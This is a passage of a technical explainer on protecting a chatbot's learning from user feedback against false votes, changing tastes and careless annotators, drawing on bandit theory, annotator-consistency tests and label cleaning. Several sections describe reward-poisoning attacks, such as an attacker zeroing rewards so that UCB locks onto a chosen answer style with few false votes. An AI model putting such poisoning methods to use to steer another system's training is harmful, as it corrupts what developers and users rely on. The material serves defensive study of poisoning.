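A developer who finds two large blocks should therefore check who is in them before discarding either. Suppose, as before, that real users pass an identity check 80% of the time and false accounts 5%. If a block is either entirely honest or entirely false, two passes in a row favour honest by at least 100 to 1, and three failures in a row favour false by at least as much. A mixed block takes more checks, and is likely because an attacker promoting short code answers votes exactly like the people who now prefer them. If 17 of 40 accounts sampled from the block of 80 pass, about half of the block is real, give or take 20 percentage points. Each check uses as much of the budget as three fresh judgements, so the 40 checks use 120 of the week's 200. The developer can then keep the block's votes but give them the combined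 weight of 40 people instead of 80.

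## How many verified rewards a learning system needs under attack

A developer can also choose which kind of answer the chatbot should give without working out who is honest. If the developer bases that choice only on trusted checks, false votes can't affect it, however many there are. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, calculate how many checks this takes for a system that keeps learning while people use it.

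### Bandits and regret

The model is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. In each of T rounds, a learner picks one of K actions and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Every action has a fixed average reward, which the learner doesn't know. The learner has to try each action often enough to find the best one, but each round spent on a worse action gives less reward on average. Regret is the total reward the best action would give on average over T rounds, minus the total reward the learner receives. An action's gap is how far its average reward falls below the best action's.

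Suppose a chatbot can answer in a short or a long style, and honest users give a thumbs up to 60% of short answers and 50% of long ones, a gap of 0.1. At the example stream's rate of 10,000 votes a week, a million rounds take 100 weeks. A chatbot that always gives long answers has a regret of 100,000 over those rounds. This regret is linear, meaning it grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. The best algorithms' regret grows only with log T. Leaving out constants, their regret after a million rounds is about 140, which is the natural logarithm of a million (13.8) divided by the gap.

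One such algorithm is Upper Confidence Bound (UCB). It gives each action a score of

average observed reward + √(8 log t / N),

where t is the current round and N is the number of times it has tried the action, and it picks the action with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for actions with little evidence, so UCB keeps returning to them occasionally.

### Why a few false rewards are enough

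Rangi and colleagues assume a strong attacker, who sees each action and its reward before deciding whether to alter the reward. The attacker wants the learner to use one particular action, and changes the reward to 0 whenever the learner picks another. An algorithm with regret of order log T soon rarely tries the other actions, so the attacker has few rewards to change. The expected number of false rewards is of order (K − 1) × log T / μ², where μ is the true average reward of the attacker's preferred action.

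If the attacker wants long answers, μ is 0.5 and the formula gives 55 false votes, ignoring constants. Against UCB with the bonus above, the attacker would need about 420. The chatbot then gives long answers in nearly all of the million rounds, and its regret is close to 100,000. The attacker needs far fewer false votes than in the code example because the chatbot gives so few short answers that honest users can rarely vote on them.

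Contamination that grows more slowly than log T can't make UCB's regret linear. Rangi and colleagues prove that after enough rounds (about 13,000 with two actions), UCB has tried every action at least log(t/2) times by round t, whatever rewards it has observed, because the bonus of a neglected action eventually exceeds any score that the others can reach. Contamination that grows more slowly than this therefore changes the averages too little to outweigh the bonus.

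Other researchers have designed algorithms that tolerate more contamination. Let K be the number of actions and C the total amount by which the attacker changes rewards. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) reports that the main term in the 2018 bound was K × C multiplied by the sum of 1/gap, while the 2019 bound added that sum to K × C instead. With two actions, a gap of 0.1 and C = 1,000, this reduces the term from 20,000 to 2,010, ignoring constants and logarithms. In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) prove a similar additive bound against an attacker who sees each action before changing its reward, provided the learner knows an upper limit on C.

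None of these algorithms can avoid a regret of order C in the worst case. If the attacker can alter every reward, C grows in proportion to T, and so does the regret of any algorithm that relies only on observed rewards.

### Verifying until one action is clearly best

Rangi and colleagues therefore let the learner pay to see a round's true reward. Their simplest defence, Secure-ETC, is a version of a method called explore-then-commit:

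1. Try the actions in turn and verify every reward.
2. Stop when the probability of choosing the wrong action as the best is at most 1/T.
3. Use the winning action in all remaining rounds and ignore every later reward.

False rewards have no effect because the learner receives the true rewards in the first stage and doesn't use rewards after that. A wrong choice loses at most T times the gap, so limiting its probability to 1/T keeps the expected loss no larger than the gap. A fixed number of trials would not work because the number required depends on the gap, which is unknown.

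The expected number of verifications is of order log T / gap², summed over every action except the best. The table gives this quantity for two actions and a million rounds, ignoring constant factors.

| Gap | Verifications | Weeks at 200 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 154 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1,382 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 5,526 | 28 |
| 0.01 | 138,155 | 691 |

The number of verifications needed depends far more on the gap than on the number of rounds. With a gap of 0.1, going from one million to ten million rounds adds only 230 verifications.

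The size of the constants depends on what the developer already knows. If the developer knew the approval rates were 60% and 50% and only had to find out which style had which rate, each check would give about 0.020 nats of evidence, and Wald's test would take about 680 checks. If the rates are unknown, the developer also has to rule out that both rates are about 55%. Each check then gives only 0.005 nats, and even the best test takes about 2,700 checks, or 14 weeks.

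Secure-ETC has a small chance of still exploring when the last round comes. Rangi and colleagues also propose Secure-UCB, which mixes exploration and use:

1. Try each action once and verify the reward.
2. In each later round, pick the action with the highest score. The score is the average verified reward plus √(400 log T / N), where N counts only verified rewards.
3. Estimate the smallest gap cautiously, by taking the lowest plausible average for the leading action and subtracting the highest plausible average for any rival. If the result is negative, use 0.
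4. Verify the new reward if the chosen action has at most 1,200 × log T / (estimated gap)² verified rewards so far, and otherwise ignore it. An estimated gap of 0 means that the learner always verifies.

Secure-UCB's regret and number of verifications grow at the same rates as Secure-ETC's, but its constants are too large for it to be usable over a million rounds. With a gap of 0.1, the limit in the last step is about 1.66 million verified rewards per action, so the learner would almost certainly verify the reward in every round. Smaller constants may well be enough in practice, but the proof doesn't cover them.

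Any algorithm with regret of order log T needs at least order log T verifications. In the proof, the attacker replaces every unverified reward with 0, whichever action the learner picks, so only verified rewards contain information. After N of them, the probability of picking a wrong action is still at least about

e^(−N × KL),

where KL is the KL divergence between the two actions' rewards, or 0.020 nats in the example. If the developer stopped after one week's 200 checks, this probability would be at least 1.8%, which costs about 1,800 over a million rounds. The formula is only a rough guide here because the theorem applies to sufficiently long runs. To keep the total cost near log T, the probability has to fall roughly as fast as 1/T, which takes a number of checks proportional to log T.

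All of these results assume that a check reveals the true reward. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent is a fresh judgement from a reviewer who shares the users' tastes. Asking account holders to confirm their votes gives less information, because a denial shows that a vote is false without showing what an honest user would have said. Rangi and colleagues leave open how well a learner could do with checks that reveal only whether a reward is false.

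Before seeing each vote, the developer should also decide whether to check it. If reviewers check only votes that look suspicious, the average of the checked votes won't represent the rest. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) describes the same problem in choosing the best of several systems with a cheap AI judge and occasional human audits.

### A fixed number of checks

A developer may have to set the total number of checks, N, in advance. Rangi and colleagues prove that if contamination is unlimited, the regret in the worst case is then at least

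c × T × √(K/N),

where c is a constant. For two actions, the steps of their proof give c ≈ 0.058. With 1,400 checks and a million rounds, the regret is at least about 2,200, and it takes four times as many checks to halve this.

This is consistent with Secure-ETC's regret of order log T, because that result holds the gap fixed and lets the number of checks depend on it. The proof for a fixed budget instead sets the gap to 0.25 × √(K/N), which is just too small for N checks to detect reliably. With 1,400 checks, this gap is 0.0094, and Secure-ETC would need about 155,000 verifications to handle it, ignoring constant factors. A developer who doesn't know the gap can't tell in advance whether 1,400 checks will be enough.

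Rangi and colleagues conclude that full recovery is impossible unless N grows in proportion to T, which means the learner must verify a fixed fraction of all rewards. They use a demanding standard for full recovery, under which the learner must match the worst-case regret over all possible gaps that it would have without an attacker. That regret is of order √(KT), or about 1,400 in the example. If each verification counts as much as one unit of regret, the sum of verifications and regret is at least of order T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million rounds.

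The worst case does limited harm to a chatbot, however. With a gap of 0.0094, choosing the wrong style loses fewer than one thumbs up per 100 answers. A developer could therefore decide on the smallest difference worth acting on and budget enough checks to detect it. Ignoring gaps below 0.05, for example, limits the loss to five thumbs up per 100 answers and requires about 5,500 checks, before constant factors.

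### Limiting what unverified votes can do

Secure-ETC discards every unverified vote, including the honest ones. Secure-BARBAR, a third algorithm from Rangi and colleagues, uses these votes but limits their effect. It extends BARBAR, a 2019 algorithm for bandits with corrupted rewards:

1. Divide a budget of B checks equally among the actions, and verify each action's rewards until its share runs out.
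2. Work in stages that tend to get longer. Within each stage, pick actions at random, giving more rounds to those with a small estimated gap.
3. At the end of a stage, calculate each action's average reward. If it lies too far from the action's verified average, replace it with the nearest value in a band around the verified average.
4. Use the resulting averages to update the gaps, and start the next stage.

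The band extends in both directions by

(previous estimate of the gap) / 16 + √(ln(2/β) / (2n)),

where n is the number of checks per action and β is the permitted probability that the verified averages are misleading. Suppose β is 5%, the previous estimate is 0.1 for both styles, and the verified averages come out at exactly 60% and 50%. With 1,400 checks in total, the band is 5.8 percentage points on either side. An attacker who gives every short answer a thumbs down and every long one a thumbs up could move the averages to 54.2% and 55.8%, which reverses their order. With 2,800 checks, the band narrows to 4.3 points, and short answers stay ahead by 55.7% to 54.3%.

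Ignoring logarithms and the dependence on K, the regret caused by the attack is of order C or T/√B, whichever is smaller. The checks therefore limit the damage however large C becomes. This guarantee describes how regret grows, but it gives no useful limit on the loss in the example, because the constants in the proof make the bound far larger than 100,000, the maximum possible loss.

Secure-BARBAR's guarantee covers only weak attackers, who must choose their changes before they see which action the learner picks. Choosing actions at random protects the learner because these attackers have to guess where their changes will matter. *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024) argues that strong attackers, who see the action first, are more realistic, since a malicious user of a recommendation system sees the recommendation before giving feedback. People who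 vote on a chatbot's answer also see it first, but they control only their own accounts, while the strong attacker in these proofs can alter anyone's reward.

Rangi and colleagues outline a version with a similar bound for strong attackers, but the learner has to know C in advance. They leave the case of an unknown C open, and few developers could reliably estimate the maximum number of false votes to expect.

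### Comparisons and subjects

For comparisons, the corresponding model is the dueling bandit, in which the learner shows two actions and observes only which one the user prefers. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, study people whose judgements become more accurate with experience. In round t, the error in how someone values the two actions is at most of order t^(ρ−1), with ρ between 0 and 1. They prove that regret over T rounds is at least of order √T or T^ρ, whichever is larger. With ρ = 0.75, the permitted error in the millionth round is about 3% of its initial size, but regret after a million rounds is at least of order 31,600. Their model has no human checks and assumes that people's underlying preferences stay fixed.

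Verification also helps when raters are honest on some subjects and not on others. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, consider a learner that observes the context of each decision, such as the topic of a question, and receives scores from several evaluators. They state that without checks, the worst-case regret is at least

¼ × gap × (share of rounds in the disputed contexts) × T

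if most evaluators are false there. If the dispute concerns code, which is 30% of the stream, this comes to 7,500 over a million rounds with a gap of 0.1. Their printed proof has a flaw, since the false evaluators give the same scores in both of the situations that are supposed to look identical, while the honest evaluators' scores differ. Steinhardt and colleagues' argument about swapped groups repairs it, because the attacker can copy the honest evaluators with the answers reversed.

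The CESA-LinUCB algorithm checks each round with a fixed probability p and uses the checks to learn where to trust each evaluator. The regret from this learning is of order √(T × d/p), where T is the number of rounds and d measures how complicated the pattern of false scores is. With 200 checks in 10,000 rounds (p = 0.02) and d = 2, the formula gives 1,000 before constants and logarithms, and halving the number of checks raises this by 41%. In experiments, the algorithm recovered the true rewards when 80% of evaluators were adversarial, while methods based on the mean or median score failed.

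*Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (Shi, 2026) finds a similar threshold for a team of learners that judge actions on several qualities at once. Without verified data, the team's regret is linear when an attacker can corrupt a fixed fraction of everything it observes. Once the team has on the order of K × log T / gap² verified observations, its regret no longer depends on the amount of corruption. The learners share confidence intervals calculated only from verified rewards, which an attacker can't forge.

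### When honest preferences change

Every guarantee so far assumes that the true average rewards never change. If they do change, Secure-ETC can't adapt, because it stops checking once it commits. If users come to prefer long answers in week 50, a chatbot that has committed to short answers keeps giving them for the remaining 50 weeks and loses 50,000 in reward, assuming the gap is still 0.1. Mendelson and Tadmor prove in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) that one change right after the exploration stage can make an explore-then-commit algorithm lose at least (1 − 1/K) × T, or half of the maximum possible reward when K is 2. They don't discuss verification, but their result also applies to Secure-ETC, because it too ignores everything after it commits.

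Secure-UCB has the same weakness, though less obviously. Once it ignores a reward, its averages, counts and scores stay the same, so it picks the same action and ignores the reward in every remaining round.

An algorithm that does very well when rewards are fixed can do badly when they change, because it almost never tries an inferior action and so can't notice when that action becomes the best one. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, prove that any algorithm with regret of order log T under fixed rewards has regret of at least order T / log T in some case where rewards change. For a million rounds, that is 72,000 before constants. No algorithm can guarantee regret below order √T in both cases, so an algorithm that follows drift must keep trying actions that currently look worse.

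Secure-BARBAR rejects honest change for a different reason: it makes all its checks at the start and keeps the band around the old verified averages. Suppose approval of short answers falls from 60% to 50% while approval of long ones rises from 50% to 60%. With 2,800 early checks, the algorithm records the new averages as 55.7% for short answers and 54.3% for long ones, so it keeps preferring short answers. With 1,400 checks, the wider band would let it follow the change, but would also let the attacker reverse the order.

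Garivier and Moulines analyse sliding-window UCB, which handles drift by using only the most recent rewards. A shorter window adapts faster but leaves less evidence to learn from. Mendelson and Tadmor show that with any window length, the worst-case regret is at least of order T^(2/3) even with at most one change, a case where other algorithms come close to √T. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) gives a lower bound of order T^(2/3) for every algorithm when preferences change gradually. Discarding old votes also gives recent false votes more weight.

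Some later work comes closer to combining checks with drift. Ghasemi and Crowley's random checks continue for as long as the system runs, so they would produce evidence of a change, but the guarantee assumes fixed rewards. *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (2026) studies a service that sends each request to one of several language models, whose quality may change. It allows audits by human comparison or a trusted evaluator, but does not model an attacker. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) lists a 2024 defence for corrupted bandits whose rewards change. None of these results covers an attacker, drift and a limited number of human checks together, so any plan for all three is an extrapolation.

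Secure-ETC needs an error probability of one in a million because it never revisits its choice. The formulas suggest that a developer who keeps checking, and can therefore correct a mistake later, could accept about one in 100. With a gap of 0.1, that takes about 460 checks, ignoring constant factors (4.605/0.01), or a little over two weeks of the budget. A complete reversal of preferences would add about 2,300 to regret in that time. With a gap of 0.05, the same error probability takes about 1,840 checks, or nine weeks, so checks alone could not keep up with preferences that reversed every two months. Half of the checks should go to the style that the chatbot no longer uses. Reviewers can judge those answers without showing them to users, so these checks use the budget but add no regret.

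## How many checks it takes to judge one annotator

Developers also have to judge each annotator to decide whom to keep, retrain or stop paying. Bad labels often come from annotators who are tired or rushed and don't mean to mislead anyone. In the data, these annotators can look like attackers or like honest raters whose taste has changed, because all three disagree with a reviewer more often than before. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) calculates how many labels a company has to inspect to tell careful annotators from careless ones. It assumes that annotators have no bad intent, so developers who use its methods to detect corruption have to retest those methods on that problem.

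### An annotator who sometimes guesses

In their model, an annotator pays attention to each comparison with probability η (the Greek letter eta). An attentive annotator chooses answer a with probability p, the share of the whole population that prefers a. An inattentive one tosses a coin. The probability of a label for a is therefore

½ + η × (p − ½).

The company wants to separate annotators who attend to at least a share η₁ of their items, such as 95%, from those who attend to at most η₀, such as 80%. An expert inspects n labels and gives a verdict. Liu and colleagues prove that the probability of clearing a careless annotator plus the probability of failing a careful one is at least

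½ × e^(−n × KL),

where KL is the KL divergence between the labels of the two kinds of annotator. No method of judging the labels can beat this bound, even if the expert knows the exact value of p for every comparison.

The KL divergence is tiny when a comparison is close, because careful thought and a coin toss then produce nearly the same labels. Suppose the company wants to tell an annotator who always pays attention (η = 1) from one who guesses on a fifth of the items (η = 0.8). If 60% of people prefer answer a, the first annotator chooses it 60% of the time and the second 58%. Reducing the sum of the two error probabilities to 10% then takes at least 1,940 labels. If 95% of people prefer a, the rates are 95% and 86%, and the minimum falls to 28 labels.

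Liu and colleagues calculated the bound for four public preference datasets, using the datasets' own figures or reward models to estimate p. On PKU, HelpSteer and Ultra, the company needs about 100 to 500 inspected labels per annotator to reduce the errors to a reasonable level. On Skywork, it needs far fewer because most comparisons have a clear winner. These are minimums from a formula, and a real expert would need more because they don't know p.

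The paper's example is an annotator who produces 1,000 labels a week, and the company would have to inspect a few hundred of them. A company with enough experts to do that could have them label the data instead, but someone would then have to check the experts' labels.

In the example stream, collecting 100 to 500 labels for a single account would use the whole budget for half a week to two and a half weeks. Judging all 200 accounts would take 100 to 500 weeks. An account also makes only 50 comparisons a week, so it needs two to ten weeks to produce the sample, and its owner's taste may change in that time.

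### Comparing a label with an expert's or with the annotator's own

In practice, the expert usually labels the same comparison independently and the company counts how often the two agree. Let pₑ be the probability that the expert chooses answer a. The rate of agreement is then

(1 + c × η) / 2,

where c is the average of 4 × (p − ½) × (pₑ − ½) over the comparisons. This number is 1 if both people are always certain and always on the same side, and 0 if either of them is evenly split on everything. It is negative if they tend to want opposite things. A value of 0.3 describes an annotator and an expert who, when attentive, each choose the more popular answer about 77% of the time.

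Liu and colleagues propose giving the annotator some items twice instead, and counting how often the two labels match. If an attentive person gives a different label the second time with probability δ/2, the match rate is

½ + η × (1 − δ) / 2.

This formula doesn't contain p, so it isn't affected by how far an annotator's taste differs from other people's. The table compares the two methods. The last column gives the number of checks needed for odds of 100 to 1, calculated with the same formula as in Wald's test.

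| Check | Full attention | Guesses on a fifth of items | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's label, c = 0.3 | 65% | 62% | About 2,400 |
| Annotator's own repeat, δ = 0.1 | 95% | 86% | About 80 to 110 |
| Annotator's own repeat, δ = 0.64 | 68% | 64% | About 1,600 |

With δ at 0.1, repeats need less than a twentieth as many checks as expert review, and they use the annotator's time instead of an expert's. Liu and colleagues show that the smallest achievable error in estimating η is proportional to 1/(c√n) for expert review and 1/((1 − δ)√n) for repeats. Repeats are therefore better when 1 − δ exceeds c, which is most likely when the comparisons are close or the expert's taste differs from the annotator's.

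The advantage of repeats then depends on δ, and Liu and colleagues assumed values for it. In their examples of bonus schemes they set it to 0.02, meaning an attentive person repeats 99% of labels. The ten people mentioned earlier matched themselves only 68% of the time. If they were paying full attention, δ was 0.64, and repeats lose nearly all of their advantage (last row of the table). They matched least often on close calls, so δ is probably largest for the same comparisons that make expert review slow. A company should measure δ on its own tasks, with annotators it already trusts, before it relies on the second row.

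The formula assumes that an annotator who attended to an item the first time attends to it again. If lapses instead occur independently each time, the match rate at η = 0.8 falls to ½ + 0.64 × 0.9/2, or 79%, and fewer repeats are enough, about 30 to 45.

### A schedule for repeated items

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should find out whether annotators have any preference before deciding how to combine the annotators' responses. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for answers from 21 language models, they found 44 cases where a person had given the same answer from the same model two scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored the reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases, the content gave no plausible basis for a preference.

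They propose a cheap routine for ordinary annotation work:

1. Repeat 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, chosen at random within each type of content.
2. Put at least 20 other items between the two showings, and use different sessions if possible.
3. Collect at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator before judging anyone.

In their example, five annotators label 2,000 items each at $0.50 a label. Repeating 5% of those labels adds 500 labels and $250 to the original $5,000 budget.

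With 15 to 20 repeats, a developer can identify only the annotators who guess most often. With δ at 0.1, someone who guesses on every item matches 50% of the time instead of 95%, so about six repeats are enough to identify them at odds of 100 to 1. Identifying someone who guesses on half of the items at the same odds takes about 17 repeats. For someone who guesses on a fifth, 20 repeats give odds of only about 3 to 1. If the test has a 1% chance of failing a careful annotator, a developer who tests 200 people should also expect to fail about two careful ones in each round.

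The schedule suits paid annotators better than ordinary users. At 50 comparisons a week, repeating 5% to 8% of them gives 2.5 to 4 repeats a week, so even the minimum sample takes four to eight weeks. Users also vote on their own conversations when they feel like it, and many would ignore a request to judge an old pair of answers again.

Ghafouri and colleagues describe consistency as necessary but not sufficient for a valid preference. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will repeat every label perfectly while judging something the developer didn't ask about. Cheap repeats also can't separate people with no opinion from people who form one on the spot and are swayed by the wording. To tell them apart, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest also showing the same request in different words, which brings the total extra cost to 15% to 25%. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings,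 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points between differently worded prompts that made the same request. The most thorough version that Ghafouri and colleagues propose has the same people label 20% to 30% of the items again after one or two weeks. Together with its other tests, this raises the cost by at least 50%.

Removing inconsistent annotators can change the aggregate feedback. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each PluriHarms annotator's scores varied within a topic, relative to that person's scores in general. The more consistent half rated content 13.2 points more harmful on average, and removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. It is still unclear whether the more consistent half was right, or whether such filtering improves a reward model. A developer who starts filtering partway through a stream could mistake the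 resulting jump for drift, so the log should include the date filtering began.

### Choosing gold items

A gold item is like expert review with c close to 1, because nearly everyone agrees with the stored answer. If attentive people get 99% of gold items right, someone who guesses on a fifth of items gets 89% right. Telling the two apart at odds of 100 to 1 then takes about 30 to 60 gold items. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper with some of the same authors, similarly recommends between a few tens and a hundred. If there are too few gold items, annotators can learn to recognise them.

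The paper sets two criteria for a gold item. The answer has to be certain, because a wrong answer to a close question doesn't show whether the annotator thought about it. The item also has to look like the ordinary work, because annotators who can spot the test will save their effort for it. The paper finds candidates by running a reward model over the unlabelled comparisons and keeping those where the model's predicted preference is furthest from 50%. Among the tenth of comparisons where the model was most certain, its prediction matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets tested. The paper suggests that human experts then filter the candidates.

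They tested the second criterion on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person made nine comparisons, judging which of two answers was safer. Two of the nine were gold items, and participants earned a bonus for getting both right. Half of the participants saw gold items that looked like the other comparisons. The other half saw the same two items with an instruction such as "Please select Response 1 to receive the bonus".

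| Gold items | Accuracy on the other seven items: passed both | Failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look like ordinary items | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contain an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The disguised items separated good annotators from poor ones somewhat better. But the two gaps differ by 4.1 points, less than a third of one question per person. With 45 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. The seven other items also had clear answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about annotators who judge matters of taste.

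Selecting gold items with a reward model is risky when the stream has just changed. In the code example, a reward model trained on the new votes predicts that 95% of people prefer the shorter answer, so many comparisons that differ only in length would be among its most certain. If the votes were false, the developer would be using the attacker's preference as the answer key and would fail honest programmers who like longer answers. A reward model from before the change may be most certain about comparisons that reflect a taste people have since given up. The developer should select with the older model and have experts keep only items about facts.

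### Annotators who know the passing mark

More checks help less than the formulas suggest when annotators respond to the test. In an ordinary test, the probability of a wrong verdict falls exponentially with the number of items. But an annotator who knows that the company inspects many items can pass with effort only slightly above the mark, and so has a reason to do less. Both papers by Liu's group measure the resulting shortfall in the company's outcome compared with what it could achieve if it observed effort directly. With a single bonus for passing, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of inspected items, so going from 100 items to 400 reduces it by a factor of only about 2.3. If pay instead rises steadily with the share of items passed, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the same increase reduces it by a factor of four.

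Repeats and gold items affect an attacker's pay in the same way, but an attacker who gains more from changing the chatbot than from the bonus has little reason to care about that effect.

### Raters whose working conditions change their choices

An attentive, honest annotator can also choose differently under strain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that long exposure to distressing material may lead raters to favour answers that comfort the user immediately and delay practical advice. They offer a plan for testing this hypothesis but have no direct evidence that the effect has occurred in preference work. The evidence they cite on strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers review violent or abusive material, often at high volume and with little support.

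They argue that the possibility should be taken seriously because averaging wouldn't remove the effect. If a share f of the labels comes from people under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer by d, the overall rate rises by f × d however many labels the developer collects. For example, if f is 20% and d is 15 percentage points, a rate of 50% becomes 53%, and the reward model then scores the comforting answer 0.12 higher. Training the chatbot against that score can enlarge the effect, depending on how strongly the developer penalises departures from the original model.

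Raters who work for the same vendor on the same schedule may also shift together. If they do, a thousand raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, give about as much evidence as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF annotators.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for choices that change during a session or after a run of distressing prompts. Their hypothesis would lose support if choices stayed stable once an auditor had allowed for the topic, the model version and changes to the instructions. An auditor needs fewer labels if the strained sessions are separated from the rest before testing. If rested raters choose the comforting answer 50% of the time, telling an overall rate of 53% from 50% takes about 2,600 labels at odds of 100 to 1. If the rate in the strained sessions alone is 65%, about 100 labels from those sessions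 are enough.

The planned pilot study would give 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral, to three successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model, and measure features such as how early in an answer the reassurance comes. Differences between the versions could show that the measurements work. But the pilot can't show how strain affects human raters, because GPT-4o, rather than people, judged new comparisons used to train the model. Testing that cause would require rating histories that only developers and their vendors hold, or a controlled experiment.

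Votes cast under strain are closest to honest feedback that is a poor guide for training. People mean them at the time but might choose differently after a rest, so strain fits neither drift nor corruption well. A trusted reviewer with the same workload may be affected in the same way, so the developer needs reviewers who work under different conditions. Giving the same annotators the same comparisons at the start and end of a shift would test the effect of strain more directly.

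### The same tools on drift and corruption

Suppose a developer uses these tools on accounts in the example stream after the share of votes for short code answers has risen to 95%.

| Check | Careless rater | Honest rater whose taste changed | Attacker who owns the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's label | Agreement falls | Agreement falls if the expert kept the old taste | Agreement falls where the expert disagrees |
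| Repeat, both showings after the change | Many mismatches | Normal | Normal, or suspiciously good |
| Repeat, one showing before the change and one after | Mismatches in both directions | Mismatches on code, nearly all from long to short | The same, if the account used to vote differently |
| Gold item about a fact | Often wrong | Normal | Normal, if the attacker reads the answers |

Expert review is the least useful of these for finding a cause, because the company has to know c to work out η. If an attentive annotator's taste moves away from the expert's and c falls from 0.30 to 0.24, agreement drops from 65% to 62%. The company would see the same drop if the annotator had started guessing on a fifth of the items.

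Showing an annotator the same comparison twice within a week tests them against their own earlier answer, so differences in taste between annotators don't affect the result. However, a script that always picks the shorter answer passes every one of these checks. A perfect record is only weak evidence that an annotator is a script, because it takes 90 matches in a row to distinguish 100% consistency from 95% at odds of 100 to 1, and an attacker can avoid a perfect record by adding a few random votes.

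The spacing of repeats matters most for honest annotators. Suppose a programmer used to prefer long code answers and now prefers short ones. If each repeated comparison is shown once before the change and once after, the labels match on about 5% of code comparisons and 95% of everything else. Code makes up 30% of the stream, so the overall match rate is 68%. An annotator who guessed on 60% of items would have the same rate, so a developer who looked only at the overall rate would drop an attentive annotator whose preferences had changed.

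The direction and subject of the mismatches distinguish a guesser from an annotator whose taste has changed. A guesser's reversals are scattered over all subjects and go from short to long as often as from long to short, so the chance of seven in a row from long to short is 1 in 128. The developer should also distinguish two kinds of repeat. Repeats about 20 items apart, or three days at 50 comparisons a week, test attention, and a change in taste is unlikely to fall between them. Repeats further apart test whether taste has changed, and the developer doesn't have to plan for them because the log already holds comparisons from before the change. Repeating two old code comparisons is enough for one account. If the owner reverses both, the odds are 361 to 1 in favour of a changed choice over a steady one.

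A hijacked account shows the same two reversals, and so does an account that an attacker opened early and used honestly for a while. The reversals help establish when the change happened, but not what caused it.

Drift can't explain a wrong answer to a gold item about a fact. The developer can make such items harder for a script by including pairs in which only the shorter program is broken. A script that always votes for the shorter answer fails all of these, while an attacker who reads both programs passes but has to spend some time on every vote. An account that has switched from long to short code answers may still answer repeats consistently within the week and pass the gold items. Its owner may be an honest programmer or a patient attacker, and an identity check or a fresh judgement from a confirmed user is more useful next than another repeat.

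## Choosing which individual labels to check again

Repeats and gold items test a rater, but a developer who also wants to correct the feedback has to decide which of the week's 10,000 comparisons to show to reviewers. Medical researchers have the same problem. One public collection contains 112,000 chest X-rays labelled by an unreliable program that read the doctors' reports, and radiologists have time to look at only some of them again. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, 2021) proposed active label cleaning, which means ranking the labels by how likely each is to be wrong and checking the most likely errors first.

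### The loop and the score

The method works as follows:

1. Train a model on the existing labels, using a technique that discourages it from memorising wrong ones.
2. Give every label a score, which is highest when the label contradicts a confident prediction.
3. Show the highest-scoring item to annotators, one at a time, until one label has more votes than any other. The old label counts as a vote.
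4. Take that item off the list and move to the next. Retrain the model on the corrected labels at intervals.
5. Stop when the budget runs out.

One annotator is enough to confirm an old label, but overturning it takes at least two, so 200 checks can overturn at most 100 labels.

The score of an item is

CE(l, p) − H(p).

CE is the cross-entropy between the recorded label l and the model's prediction p. For an item with one label, it is −ln of the probability the model gave that label. H is the entropy of the prediction and measures the model's uncertainty. With two possible answers, it ranges from 0 for complete certainty to 0.693 for an even split. The table gives the score for two votes.

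| Recorded vote | Model's probability of that vote | Cross-entropy | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter answer | 5% | 2.996 | 0.199 | 2.797 |
| Shorter answer | 40% | 0.916 | 0.673 | 0.243 |

Subtracting the entropy moves ambiguous items down the list, because annotators disagree about them and need more votes to reach a majority. The subtraction matters most when there are many possible labels. Suppose a photo is labeled "cat", but the model gives that label a probability of 5%. The score is 2.80 if the model gives the other 95% to "dog", but 0.71 if it spreads the 95% evenly over nine other animals.

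With two possible answers and one label per item, the formula simplifies to (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/p), where p is now the probability of the recorded label. This rises steadily as p falls below 50%, so subtracting the entropy doesn't change the order of the suspicious labels, those with p below 50%. That may be why Bernhardt and colleagues found that the entropy made little difference on X-rays with yes-or-no labels. Preference votes also have two possible answers, so a developer can rank the suspicious ones by cross-entropy alone.

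### How much the ranking saves

Bernhardt and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR10H, which has 10,000 small photos in ten categories with about 51 human labels per photo, and on 26,684 chest X-rays labeled for whether they show signs of pneumonia. At the start, 15% of the photo labels and about 13% of the X-ray labels were wrong. They simulated relabeling by drawing each new label from the real spread of opinion about that image, so a new label could also be wrong.

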